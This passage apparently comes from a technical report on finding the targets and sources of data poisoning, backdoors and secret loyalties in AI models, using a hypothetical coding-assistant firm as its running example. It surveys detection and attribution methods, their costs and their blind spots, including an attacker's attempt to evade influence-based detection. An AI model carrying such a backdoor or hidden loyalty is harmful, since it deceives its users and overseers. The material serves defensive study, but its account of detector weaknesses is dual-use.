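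Cloud providers need a different comparison, because one may really be better than another. Brackenware could describe two services, ask the assistant which one suits a customer, then swap the names and ask again. An unbiased assistant's recommendation should mostly follow the description. If the assistant recommends the same name both times, it may be biased towards that name or may be using information about the real company, so the next step would be to compare its answers with those of an unrelated model.

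### The cost of testing a whole list

The lists of 25 and 2,000 possible principals discussed earlier come from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which proposes that auditors "just enumerate and test". The level 4 results allow a rough estimate of how many answers this would take.

Let h be the chance that one answer reveals the loyalty when the auditor asks about the right name. If the answers are independent, the chance that none of n answers reveals it is (1 − h)ⁿ. At the best rate for a single technique, 17%, the chance of at least one detection in 17 answers is 1 − 0.83¹⁷, or about 96%. If h is 3%, the auditor needs 99 answers for a 95% chance of at least one detection.

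| Detection rate per answer | Answers per name | 25 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17 | 425 | 34,000 |
| 3% | 99 | 2,475 | 198,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough | – | – |

At one cent per answer, the longest test in the table would cost less than $2,000, so the price of the answers is not a serious objection to the plan, even for Brackenware.

A more serious problem is that the 17% detection rate applies to the best technique on one model, and an auditor would not know in advance which technique that was. Direct questions worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, but text continuation worked best on the 32-billion-parameter one. An auditor who split the answers equally among all five techniques would have averaged a detection rate of 3% to 6% on the first four models and needed roughly 50 to 90 answers per name.

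The answers may not be independent either. If two of the auditor's 10 prompts work 85% of the time and the other eight never work, the average is still 17%, but someone who repeats one prompt 17 times has only about a 20% chance of success. Using many different prompts is much safer than repeating a few.

False alarms add more work. At the 1% rate assumed earlier, testing a list of 2,000 names would produce about 20 false alarms, so a flagged name picked at random would probably be innocent, even if the test had also flagged the real principal.

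Getting the false-alarm rate down to 1% may take far more answers. In the control test, the wrong politicians produced detections in 4% to 8% of answers. At these rates, an auditor who flagged every name with at least one detection in 17 answers would flag between 1,000 and 1,500 wrong names out of 2,000. The auditor would have to look for names with unusually many detections instead. Suppose the right name produces a detection in 18% of answers and each wrong name in 6%. With 120 answers per name and a threshold of 15 detections, the test would flag the right name about 95% of the time and fewer than 1% of the wrong ones. That requires 240,000 answers for the long list, seven times as many as in the first calculation.

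This calculation uses rates from level 5, where the auditor also knows the trigger. An auditor who didn't know it would have to try different triggers for each name. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible principal and trigger, but warn that even a moderately broad search would be computationally prohibitive. With 50 possible triggers and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, 25 names would need 25,000 conversations and 2,000 names would need two million.

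Brackenware couldn't afford to run two million long conversations, though a leading AI company probably could. But more computing power doesn't help if the right trigger isn't among the 50. The researchers recommend using a threat model to decide which combinations to try first, and grouping similar triggers so that one test covers several. Brackenware could test "works for a bank" as one trigger before trying individual banks.

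### How much a correct guess helps

Knowing the target helps most when the behaviour appears whenever the subject comes up. One hidden behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. An investigator that could only chat with the model identified the bias in one of 16 attempts. When it also had a tool that exposed related concepts inside the model, it began to ask about AI policy and succeeded in eight attempts. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Once it had the right subject, it often needed only a few questions to confirm the bias.

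In contrast, the loyalty to the politician appeared only when the conversation involved the right person and the right kind of user, and seemed real. An auditor who knew only one of these details learned little or nothing. Brackenware should therefore expect its list to be more useful for the slanted database comparisons, which any customer might ask for, than for a flaw that appears only in certain military code. For the narrower entries, the list needs details such as file names, programming languages and the kind of job, and each added detail makes a wrong guess more likely.

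A wrong guess can also take time away from more productive tests. In the same study, the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read summaries of earlier Petri conversations. In attempts where it read them, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of these attempts it used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Brackenware should reserve some testing time for methods that don't need a list of targets.

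Lamerton and Roger's figures are a poor guide to the exact detection rate for any other attack. They studied one kind of loyalty in one family of models with at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A larger model might conceal a loyalty better, or it might apply the loyalty more consistently and so reveal it in more situations. They also did not test the models' internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne expect such tests to find some backdoors that black-box tests miss.

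This uncertainty limits how much a clean result can reassure a defender. Suppose Brackenware thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant is secretly loyal to a particular cloud provider. If each direct question were known to have a 17% chance of revealing such a loyalty, 17 clean answers would reduce the chance of a secret loyalty to less than 0.5%. But if there is only a 50% chance that direct questions work on this kind of loyalty at all, the same 17 answers would reduce the chance of a secret loyalty to about 5.5%, and a million more would reduce it only to 5.3%. After the first 17, Brackenware would learn more by giving the assistant a realistic job in which the provider could win a contract.

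## Inferring the target when there is no list

A test built from a candidate list can find only the targets that the defender thought of. Target identification starts instead from the training data or the trained model. A defender who has the training data can look for examples that have an unusually strong effect on particular predictions, and one who has only the model can look for an output that it is suspiciously easy to push towards. Either search can reveal something about the target before the defender knows who the attacker is.

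Hammoudeh and Lowd defined the task in 2022 as deciding whether a test input is the target of an attack. They knew of no earlier work on it beyond very simple cases. Existing defences were designed to remove poison or limit its effect, and defenders learned little from them about what the attacker wanted.

Their method relies on the fact that most attackers can add only a few training examples, so each one has to strongly influence the target's prediction. If the retailer slips 50 corrupted emails into a spam filter's 50,000 training emails, those 50 have to outweigh thousands of uncorrupted ones whenever the filter classifies the competitor's offers. The filter's prediction for an ordinary email, by contrast, depends on many training emails, most of which have a weak effect. A defender can therefore look for inputs whose predictions depend on an unusually large number of very influential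 examples.

### Measuring influence

An influence estimate measures how much one training example contributed to one prediction. The most direct way to measure this would be to remove the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. For the spam filter, that would mean training 50,000 more filters, so researchers use approximations.

One approximation, TracIn, uses the steps of the model's training. At each step, the training program calculates the model's error (the loss) on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. TracIn estimates how much each step that used a particular example also reduced the loss on the test input. It measures that loss against the label the finished model gives, even if that label is wrong. A corrupted email gets a high score if training on it repeatedly made the filter more likely to classify the competitor's offer as spam.

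Calculating this exactly would be slow, so TracIn uses gradients. An example's gradient shows, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the loss on that example. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a step that reduces the loss on one will reduce it on the other too. The estimate is:

influence = Σ (η ÷ b) × (length of training gradient) × (length of test gradient) × cosine

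The sum covers the steps that used the training example. η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and b is the number of examples in a batch. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A variant, TracInCP, scores every training example at a series of checkpoints, so the result doesn't depend on which batch an example was in.

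### Why ordinary estimates overlook poison

When a model already predicts an example's label confidently, the example's loss and gradient are small, so TracIn gives it little influence. Models often learn poisoned examples quickly because the examples share a distinctive feature. Each of the retailer's 50 emails is easy to learn partly because the other 49 contain the same pattern, so all 50 can look unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this effect the low-loss penalty and found it in all four estimators they examined.

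They demonstrated the problem with a test they had made unrealistically easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "aeroplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, so the 150 added zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

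The solution is to divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. Suppose the test email's gradient has a length of 1, and ignore η and b, which are the same for both training emails:

| Training email | Gradient length | Cosine | Influence before | Influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| Clean | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Before the change, the clean email appears about 53 times as influential as the poisoned one, but afterwards the poisoned email appears 9.5 times as influential as the clean one.

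Applying this change to TracInCP gives an estimator called GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GAS = Σ (η ÷ b) × cosine

The sum now covers the checkpoints. In the experiment with the zeros, GAS performed best, and its five top-ranked examples were consistently zeros. Normalising the gradients discards some real information, since an example with a long gradient moves the model further. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept this, but argue that the older estimators depended almost entirely on gradient length. A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer of the network separately, so that a few layers with long gradients don't outweigh the rest.

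### From influence to a target

Hammoudeh and Lowd call their full procedure FIT, a framework for identifying targets. The defender needs the training data, the checkpoints and a set of test inputs to analyse.

1. For each test input, calculate the GAS influence of every training example.
2. Turn these influences into anomaly scores by subtracting their median and dividing by a measure of their spread. FIT uses a measure that a few extreme values can't distort, since the poison itself would otherwise inflate it.
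3. Record a score near the top of the list, such as the tenth highest. Using the tenth instead of the highest prevents a single odd training example from making an input look like a target.
4. Rank the test inputs by this number. The input at the top is the most likely target.
5. Remove the training examples with the highest anomaly scores for that input, retrain the model and check its prediction again. Repeat until the wrong prediction disappears.

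In the example, suppose the influences on the competitor's email have a median of 0 and a spread of 0.05. The poisoned training email then scores 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and the clean one scores 2. If all 50 poisoned emails score about 19, the tenth-highest score for the competitor's email is also about 19. For an ordinary email, the influences of clean examples roughly follow a bell curve. The tenth-highest of its 50,000 scores would be about 3.5, so the competitor's email would stand out clearly.

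Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on four published attacks. Two were backdoors, and the other two changed the prediction for one chosen input without a trigger.

| Data | Poisoned examples | Ranking of targets | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, backdoor | 30 per spoken digit, with 3,000 clean recordings | Almost perfect | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Images, backdoor | 150 in 10,000 | Almost perfect | 87.6% | 0.50% |
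| Film reviews, no trigger | 50, with 67,349 clean examples | Almost perfect | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, no trigger | 50 in 25,000 | Target usually first | 65.1% | 0.02% |

FIT runs until the attack fails on the input it is analysing, so the clean-up's effect on other inputs is more impressive. Removing the poison linked to one target cut the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

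They also simulated an attacker who knew about GAS and tried to make the poison look less influential. In the image attack without a trigger, on which their method had done worst, the target's average position in the ranking slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. This is encouraging, but they tested only one way of evading detection on one kind of attack, and memory limits forced them to use a weaker version of that attack. They expect FIT to struggle if there are very few poisoned examples, or so many (10% of the data, for instance) that they are no longer unusual.

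All of these experiments used successfully poisoned models, so the results show how well FIT ranks the inputs to a poisoned model, but not how often it would raise a false alarm about a clean one. Some input always ranks first, even for a clean model, so a defender would need to know how high the top score usually is for similar clean models.

### The defender still chooses the inputs

With FIT, the defender no longer has to guess the attacker's motive or the harmful behaviour, but FIT can identify a target only if it is among the inputs the defender analyses. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe these as the inputs the defender is "concerned enough about to analyze".

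A random sample of inputs may not contain any that the attack targets. If the target is a competitor's emails, and they make up five in every 10,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. The defender would need about 6,000 emails for a 95% chance. With a backdoor, the input also has to contain the trigger, so if the trigger is a password, a sample of ordinary prompts would miss it. Real users' requests are a better source if the attacker has already used the password.

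Analysing thousands of inputs can be slow. On one Tesla K80, an old graphics processor, each film review took about 2.5 hours even when the program analysed five at once. Each speech recording took about eight minutes. At the film-review rate, 6,000 emails would take about 20 months. Modern processors are much faster, and the work is easy to divide among many of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd also saved time on the film reviews by using very few checkpoints to rank all the inputs roughly, then running the full analysis only on the highest-ranked ones. They saw no meaningful loss of accuracy.

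A defender can choose better inputs by using complaints, recent errors or the riskiest requests. These inputs resemble a candidate list but are much less specific. Brackenware could analyse 500 past jobs from its four customers without deciding whether to look for stolen encryption keys or weak login code. If someone has already found a harmful output, the same estimates can help trace it back to the data.

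This would cover only Brackenware's own fine-tuning. To find a target planted in the base model, it would have to examine the model itself.

### Finding the output that a backdoor favours

An image classifier with a backdoor should be unusually easy to push towards the label the attacker chose. The trigger is usually small and works on almost any picture, so it provides a shortcut to that label that other labels lack. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to look for the label without knowing the trigger. The method needs the trained model and some clean, correctly labelled pictures, but not the training data.

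Neural Cleanse considers each label in turn and searches for a patch that minimises:

error in reaching the label + λ × size of the patch

The program adjusts λ, the weight on the patch's size, so that the patch still changes the prediction on more than 99% of clean pictures. Once it has a patch for every label, it checks whether one is far smaller than the others. It scores each patch by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the typical distance, where the factor 1.4826 assumes that the sizes follow a bell curve. It then flags any patch that is smaller than the median and scores above 2. Suppose the median patch covers 80 pixels, the typical distance is 10 pixels, and the patch for one label covers only 20. That label scores (80 − 20) ÷ (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 4, so it is probably the attacker's target.

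Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean versions. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The method flagged the right label each time, but in a face recognition model with 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 labels that were not targets. Checking that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early. The reconstructed patch was sometimes quite unlike the real trigger, so the method is more reliable for identifying the target label than the trigger.

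How much the label reveals about the target depends on the system. In the earlier example of the reading glasses, the label would be the name of the employee the attacker wanted to impersonate, and the security team could review that person's access. In a spam filter, the label "spam" would not show which company's emails the attacker wanted to block. Neural Cleanse could not flag that label either, because with only two labels, the two patch sizes are equally far from their median and both score about 0.67.

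A more basic problem is that the retailer's attack has no trigger to reconstruct. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that detectors that reconstruct triggers therefore miss attacks on one or a few chosen inputs. FIT can find such attacks if the defender analyses the right input, so the two approaches suit different cases.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that most labels are clean and that one small, fixed pattern works on any picture. A backdoor that responds to a photograph's overall style breaks the second assumption, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Even with ordinary patches, Lukas and Kerschbaum note that the search can get stuck and miss the backdoor. It can also find patches that work almost perfectly for labels nobody attacked. In one of their examples, the patch that made a model answer "aeroplane" looked like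 an aeroplane.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years studying such problems in its TrojAI programme, which ran competitions to detect backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call reconstructing the trigger arguably the most successful approach. They also describe "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An attacker could exploit one, but finding one doesn't show that anybody poisoned the model. One of the programme's tools checks whether a trigger is natural by comparing the reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If the trigger only adds features that distinguish aeroplanes from birds, for instance, it is probably natural.

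Recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers without clean data or strong assumptions about what they look like. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) searches the network's internal activity instead of its input images, and identifies the attacker's target class without the training set.

Defenders who have the training data can now identify the target class from that too. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each training picture as a blend of clean pictures from the same class, then looks for a class in which the leftover differences share a pattern. Averaged over the attacks on each of three image collections, the method caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. It needs a small set of trusted pictures (30 per class in the main tests) and assumes that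 the attacker chose a single class. With 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean 990 clean pictures flagged, so an investigator should examine the flagged pictures before accusing a contributor.

### Finding the attacker's text in a language model

Neural Cleanse can try every label because a classifier has a limited number of them. A language model can produce any text, so it has far too many possible outputs to check. The defender would have to search for the trigger as well.

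*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by searching only for the attacker's text. The method relies on the way language models learn to write, one token at a time. Suppose 1% of a model's training answers contain the same malicious sentence, and almost no honest answer starts the same way. Once the model has written the first few words of that sentence, nearly everything it has learned about what comes next is from the poison, so it will tend to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

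A defender can use this by supplying the first word. In one illustration, the researchers add "Click" to the end of several unrelated questions. A clean model might continue with a different phrase for each question, but the poisoned model keeps writing the same invitation to visit a malicious web address.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target sentence. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions and chooses the most likely next token, then repeats this to build a sentence. If several tokens are about equally likely, it looks one step ahead before choosing, and if the predictions are very uncertain, it abandons that sentence. Each sentence's score is the average probability of its tokens. A score above 0.9 suggests a backdoor, and the sentence shows what the attacker wanted the model to write.

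Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One poisoned model had learned to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", a simpler version of the search estimated a 26% chance of "are" and a 17% chance of "have". It followed "are" and produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 68%.

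The researchers tested 153 models, including three closed models from OpenAI. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned and clean models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five methods adapted from trigger reconstruction averaged 0.61. BAIT requires access to the probabilities of possible next tokens, but not to the model's internals. Brackenware downloaded its base model, so it could run the test itself.

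The main assumption is that the attacker wants the model to produce the same text every time. That might be true of the command in the file-path backdoor, but it isn't true of the gibberish backdoor, whose output has no fixed wording, or of a model that recommends one cloud provider in different words to each customer. The researchers tested paraphrases of the attacker's text, but the outputs of a model with a secret loyalty can vary far more than paraphrases do.

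Code is likely to be another difficult case. BAIT looks for text that stays the same from prompt to prompt, but the text of a security flaw changes to fit the program around it. Ordinary code is also full of standard phrases that a model will complete in the same way after almost any prompt, which could cause false alarms. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities instead, so the defender again has to decide what kind of harm to look for. Missing such flaws would be a serious limitation for Brackenware, because weak login code and flaws in military software are near the top of its list.

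BAIT may also be less effective against poison in pretraining, where the poisoned share is much smaller than in the fine-tuning that Shen and colleagues mainly studied. They derive a minimum probability for each next token in the attacker's target. With 1% poison and a fairly strong backdoor, this minimum is about 0.78, so the attacker's token should be the most likely one. With 0.00016% poison, the share in the 250-document experiment described earlier, the minimum is only about 0.4 to 0.5, which doesn't guarantee that. The formula makes simplifying assumptions, so a real model could behave better or worse than this.

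Reese and colleagues report that BAIT won both of TrojAI's language model rounds, with a perfect score in the round they report in detail. The poisoned models in that round had fixed sentences as both trigger and output, so for a defender, BAIT's success is good evidence about that kind of attack but very weak evidence about others. The result is therefore compatible with their view that large language models remain an unsolved security problem and that abstract triggers make traditional detection infeasible.

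Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned models produce the attacker's text with abnormally high and steady confidence, an effect they call "sequence lock". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) found that a defender can often get poisoned models to repeat whole training examples, including the trigger and the intended output. The defender can then search this leaked text for the trigger instead of trying the entire vocabulary. If Brackenware's base model repeated such an example, the company would learn about poison in data it has never seen.

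Some methods that look for triggers still depend on a list. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) requires clean prompts for every response that an attacker might want. That is easy for a model that only classifies reviews as positive or negative, but much harder for a coding assistant, where listing every possible response would be much the same job as drawing up the candidate list. The method also has to ignore words with an innocent effect, such as "magnificent", which makes a positive answer more likely even in a model that hasn't been poisoned.

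### Asking a language model to read the data

A defender can also give a language model a sample of the training data and ask what someone might be trying to teach with it. This can work even when no single example looks suspicious. For example, hundreds of answers that favour trains, tall buildings and crowded streets might suggest that someone is trying to teach the model a fondness for New York, even if each answer is as unremarkable as recommending more public transport in response to climate change.

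Researchers designed datasets to make models favour New York City, the United Kingdom, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The datasets consisted of short answers to ordinary questions and avoided naming their subjects. In an informal test of whether a model could infer the target, posted on an online forum, someone gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples from each dataset and a description of the attack that left out the subject. It identified New York, the United Kingdom and Stalin but missed Reagan and Catholicism. It often guessed countries and famous cities, so some of its success may have been luck.

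The dataset's creators then made the test more realistic. They told Claude only that the data was supposed to make a model more concise and that somebody might have poisoned it. They used the three datasets whose subjects it had already identified, and this time it got one right. It correctly identified the Stalin dataset as promoting pro-Russian and anti-Western values. It misidentified the New York dataset as encouraging a model to make things up, and the British one as meant to weaken a model's performance on design tasks.

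Three datasets are too few to give a useful detection rate. With one success, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The choice of datasets also favoured Claude, because it had already succeeded on all three with more help. But the comparison suggests that a reader does much better if it knows what type of target to look for. A defender who doesn't know the target can still ask "Which person, place or religion does this data promote?", which is an easier question than "Is anything wrong with this data?"

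Brackenware could ask for several possible explanations and test each on the trained model, rather than rely on a single guess that could be wrong. It should also give the reader some clean datasets, to see how often the reader finds a malicious purpose that isn't there.

Someone who correctly identifies what the data promotes may still not know what the model learned. Some models trained on the Stalin data came to favour Lenin, and some trained on the Catholic data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. A tester who asked only about Stalin could conclude that the attack had failed. Testers should also ask about similar people and ideas, particularly if the data promotes its subject indirectly.

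Reading examples is probably less useful when few of them are poisoned. The forum datasets were written throughout to favour their subjects, so 1,000 examples contained many clues. If Brackenware had 50 poisoned examples among 50,000, a batch of 1,000 would contain one on average. Influence estimates would have a better chance, because they can connect the 50 scattered examples through their effect on the same prediction.

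### Which methods have reached large models

The table compares what each method needs with the largest systems in the experiments described here.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it can identify | Largest systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT with GAS | Training data, checkpoints and relevant inputs | Affected inputs and the poison behind them | A text model with 125 million parameters |
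| Neural Cleanse | The model and clean pictures | The attacker's chosen label | Face recognition models covering 2,622 people |
| SCR | Training data and trusted pictures | The label and the poisoned pictures | A small image classifier |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities and 20 clean prompts | The attacker's text | Mostly models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Reading by a language model | Training data | A possible purpose | Data used to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters |

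BAIT has come closest to the scale of a current commercial system, but it was tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model when it read the forum datasets, but the models trained on that data were small. None of these experiments tested whether an unknown target could be found in one of the leading models of 2026.

The main obstacle to using FIT on a company's own fine-tuning is that the results would be harder to trust than they were for film reviews. The film review model chose between two labels, whereas a coding assistant writes hundreds of tokens. An investigator would have to decide which part of the answer to explain, and a harmful line might look as ordinary as the rest. The amount of calculation is a smaller obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 50,000 examples of similar length, each test input would need roughly 40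 times as much calculation as a film review did, but Brackenware could probably manage that for a few hundred jobs.

In the 250-document pretraining experiment, the largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If each document contained 1,000 tokens, analysing one prediction would take at least 400,000 times as much computation as it did for a film review. A defender could reduce this by searching only part of the data, but would need some idea of where the poison was likely to be.

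## Tracing an attack to its data and its author

Once someone has seen a model misbehave, an investigator can work backwards from the failure to the source of the attack. This process, called attribution, involves three separate questions: which training examples caused the behaviour, who contributed them, and who ordered the attack and why.

Suppose one of Brackenware's banks complains that the coding assistant recommends the same cloud provider for almost every job. Brackenware might trace the recommendations to 50 fine-tuning examples, all from one account at its data contractor. The account's owner may be innocent, because somebody else could have used the password. If the owner did write the examples, the cloud provider may have paid for them, but so may one of its shareholders, or a rival who hoped to see the provider accused of bribery. Software can link a failure to examples, but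 identifying who wrote them takes access logs, and finding out who paid may take bank records or a confession.

### From a failure to the examples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts from one observed failure, such as a picture that a classifier mislabelled. The investigator needs the picture, the wrong label, the model and all the training data. The model learns something from the poison that it does not learn from the innocent data, so removing the poison should make it much less confident in the wrong label, while removing innocent examples should leave it at least as confident as before.

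Removing one example at a time would reveal little, because the failure usually depends on a whole group of poisoned examples. The method therefore tests groups:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model had not learned from it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these estimates.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. Retraining from scratch would be slow, so the program briefly trains the existing model to give every label equal probability on that cluster while keeping its answers on the other examples.
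4. Check the original failure. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong label as it was before, rule the cluster out as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and repeat until there is nothing more to rule out. The examples left at the end are the suspected poison.

In one backdoor experiment, the model was about 91% confident in the wrong label. Making it forget an innocent cluster raised that confidence to about 98%, while making it forget a poisoned one lowered it to about 0.1%. The gap is large enough that the investigator can easily tell which cluster to rule out. Simple backdoors took at most four rounds. One attack without a trigger, whose poisoned pictures looked more like innocent ones, took about 11.

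Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In one case, repeating the attack without them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the researchers left out the same number of poisoned examples at random.

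Even at this accuracy, the method's error rates imply that it would wrongly flag about 25 clean pictures in one dataset of 50,000, of which 5,000 were poisoned.

The investigator also has to consider whether poison caused the failure, since every model makes mistakes. If forgetting either cluster weakens the wrong answer, the method classifies the failure as an ordinary error and stops. It produced no false positives when the researchers tested it on ordinary mistakes or on failures they had caused by altering the input to a clean model.

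### Methods for other kinds of system

Poison Forensics needs all the training data in one place. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone users train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. An investigator therefore can't look at individual examples, but can try to find out which participant sent harmful changes.

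*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FLForensics, a method for identifying the participants who poisoned a shared model. During training, the server saves the model and the participants' changes at regular intervals, by default every tenth round. After a failure, it estimates how much each participant's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

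This score alone would flag some innocent participants. If the model has mistaken a dog for a cat, a participant with thousands of genuine cat pictures will have made it more likely to answer "cat" in general. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score with a random image in place of the dog. The participant with many cat pictures should score highly on both, while an attacker should score highly only on the dog. With the first score alone, the method flagged at least 10% of the innocent participants in 13 of 15 tests. With both scores, it never flagged more than 3.8% of them, and it missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones.

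FLForensics did much worse when there was no successful attack to trace. In one test, where the trigger was so small that the backdoor almost never worked, it missed all 20 malicious participants and accused 10 of the 80 innocent ones. Jia and colleagues also describe a preliminary check of whether a failure came from a targeted attack, which correctly classified 96% of the attacked inputs and 98% of the others. An investigator should run such a check before naming anybody. FLForensics also doesn't work on attacks that damage a model indiscriminately.

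Some tracing methods make the model forget one participant's data at a time and check whether the failure disappears. These methods can miss participants who work together, because if two of them contribute the same poison, either copy may be enough to keep the attack working. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the influence estimates described earlier, which don't depend on whether anyone else holds a copy. For each participant, it averages the scores of only the most suspicious examples (32 worked well in several image tests), because a few poisoned examples would hardly change the average of a large dataset.

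UTrace is designed for data owners who train a model together under encryption. It saves compressed records during training, so an investigator can still trace a failure after the owners have deleted their data. In one image test, preparing these records took at least 374 hours, but each trace then took less than four minutes on a fast local network.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with 10 owners and set its threshold so that ordinary errors would rarely lead to an accusation. Against a simple backdoor, it identified between 95% and 99.8% of the malicious owners. Against a subtler attack on individual pictures, it identified the malicious owner half the time when there was only one, and identified none when there were four. It still ranked a malicious owner first every time. An investigator could have started with the top-ranked owner, but a high rank alone is not enough for an accusation.

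Other systems look up information in a database when they answer a question. An attacker can plant false text there without altering the training data, and the investigator then faces a similar problem. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method that starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five most relevant texts and has a language model judge whether each one encourages the wrong answer. It removes those that do, retrieves replacements, and continues until it has five texts that don't. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. If the system still gives the same wrong answer afterwards, the error probably came from the model itself.

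The language model in RAGForensics is instructed to ignore whether a text is true, so the method can't distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake. An encyclopedia page with an outdated figure supports a wrong answer just as a planted page does. Removing both may be sensible, but the outdated page didn't come from an attacker.

The method closest to Brackenware's needs is CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. It requires only the fine-tuning data and one reported piece of harmful code. A language model describes the flaw in general terms, a search program finds the 500 most similar training files, and the model checks which of them contain the same flaw. A trace takes less than a minute and costs about 33 cents.

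In the main tests, which mostly had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison. When Gao and colleagues tried Poison Forensics on the same attacks, it missed between 17% and 89%. They think clustering fails here because poisoned code looks so much like ordinary code. But in one test CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, which were only 0.05% of the clean files but about two-thirds of the files it flagged. Programmers often write insecure code by accident, so a file with a matching flaw is not necessarily part of an attack.

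| Method | Records needed | Traces a failure to | Innocent ones flagged | Guilty ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | The model and all training data | Examples | Up to 1.6% of those flagged | Up to 3.2% |
| FLForensics | Saved models and participants' changes | Participants | Up to 3.8% of innocent participants | Up to 12.5% |
| UTrace | Saved models and compressed training records | Data owners | About 0.1% of innocent owners or fewer | From under 1% to all, depending on the attack |
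| RAGForensics | The text database and a reported answer | Texts | Up to 2.7% of innocent texts | Up to 3.2% |
| CodeTracer | Fine-tuning data and a reported piece of code | Files | 40 of 80,000 clean files in one test | Up to 3% |

The percentages come from different attacks and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. It is more practical to choose a method based on the records a company has kept. A company that saved nothing during training can't use FLForensics or UTrace after an incident, but can use CodeTracer if it kept its fine-tuning data. Brackenware could use CodeTracer to trace weak login code. Tracing the slanted cloud recommendations would be harder, because CodeTracer looks for a security flaw and a sentence praising a cloud provider doesn't contain one.

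### From the examples to a contributor

To trace an example to a person, Brackenware needs a record of who supplied the example and who changed it afterwards. Shan and colleagues say that nobody can assign blame without such a record, and that keeping it accurate and safe from tampering is still an open problem.

Suppose 200 people each wrote 250 of Brackenware's 50,000 examples, and one of them wrote 50 poisoned ones. A tracing method finds all 50 but also flags 0.1% of the clean examples, or about 50 more. If these false alarms fall at random, about 44 innocent people will have at least one flagged example, so Brackenware shouldn't accuse everyone with a flagged example. But it would expect fewer than one innocent person to have three or more flagged examples, so someone with 50 stands out.

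A worker who writes most of the login code will also write most of the accidental flaws in it, so false alarms won't be spread randomly among workers. Brackenware should compare people who did similar work, and have someone read the flagged examples without seeing the workers' names.

Even a correct list of the poisoned examples may lead investigators to the wrong person. Jia and colleagues note that a malicious participant may be a genuine one whose system an attacker has taken over. A contractor's employee may have pasted in public code without noticing the problem, or used a chatbot that was itself poisoned. An attacker can also break into the company's server and change the data between the last check and the start of training.

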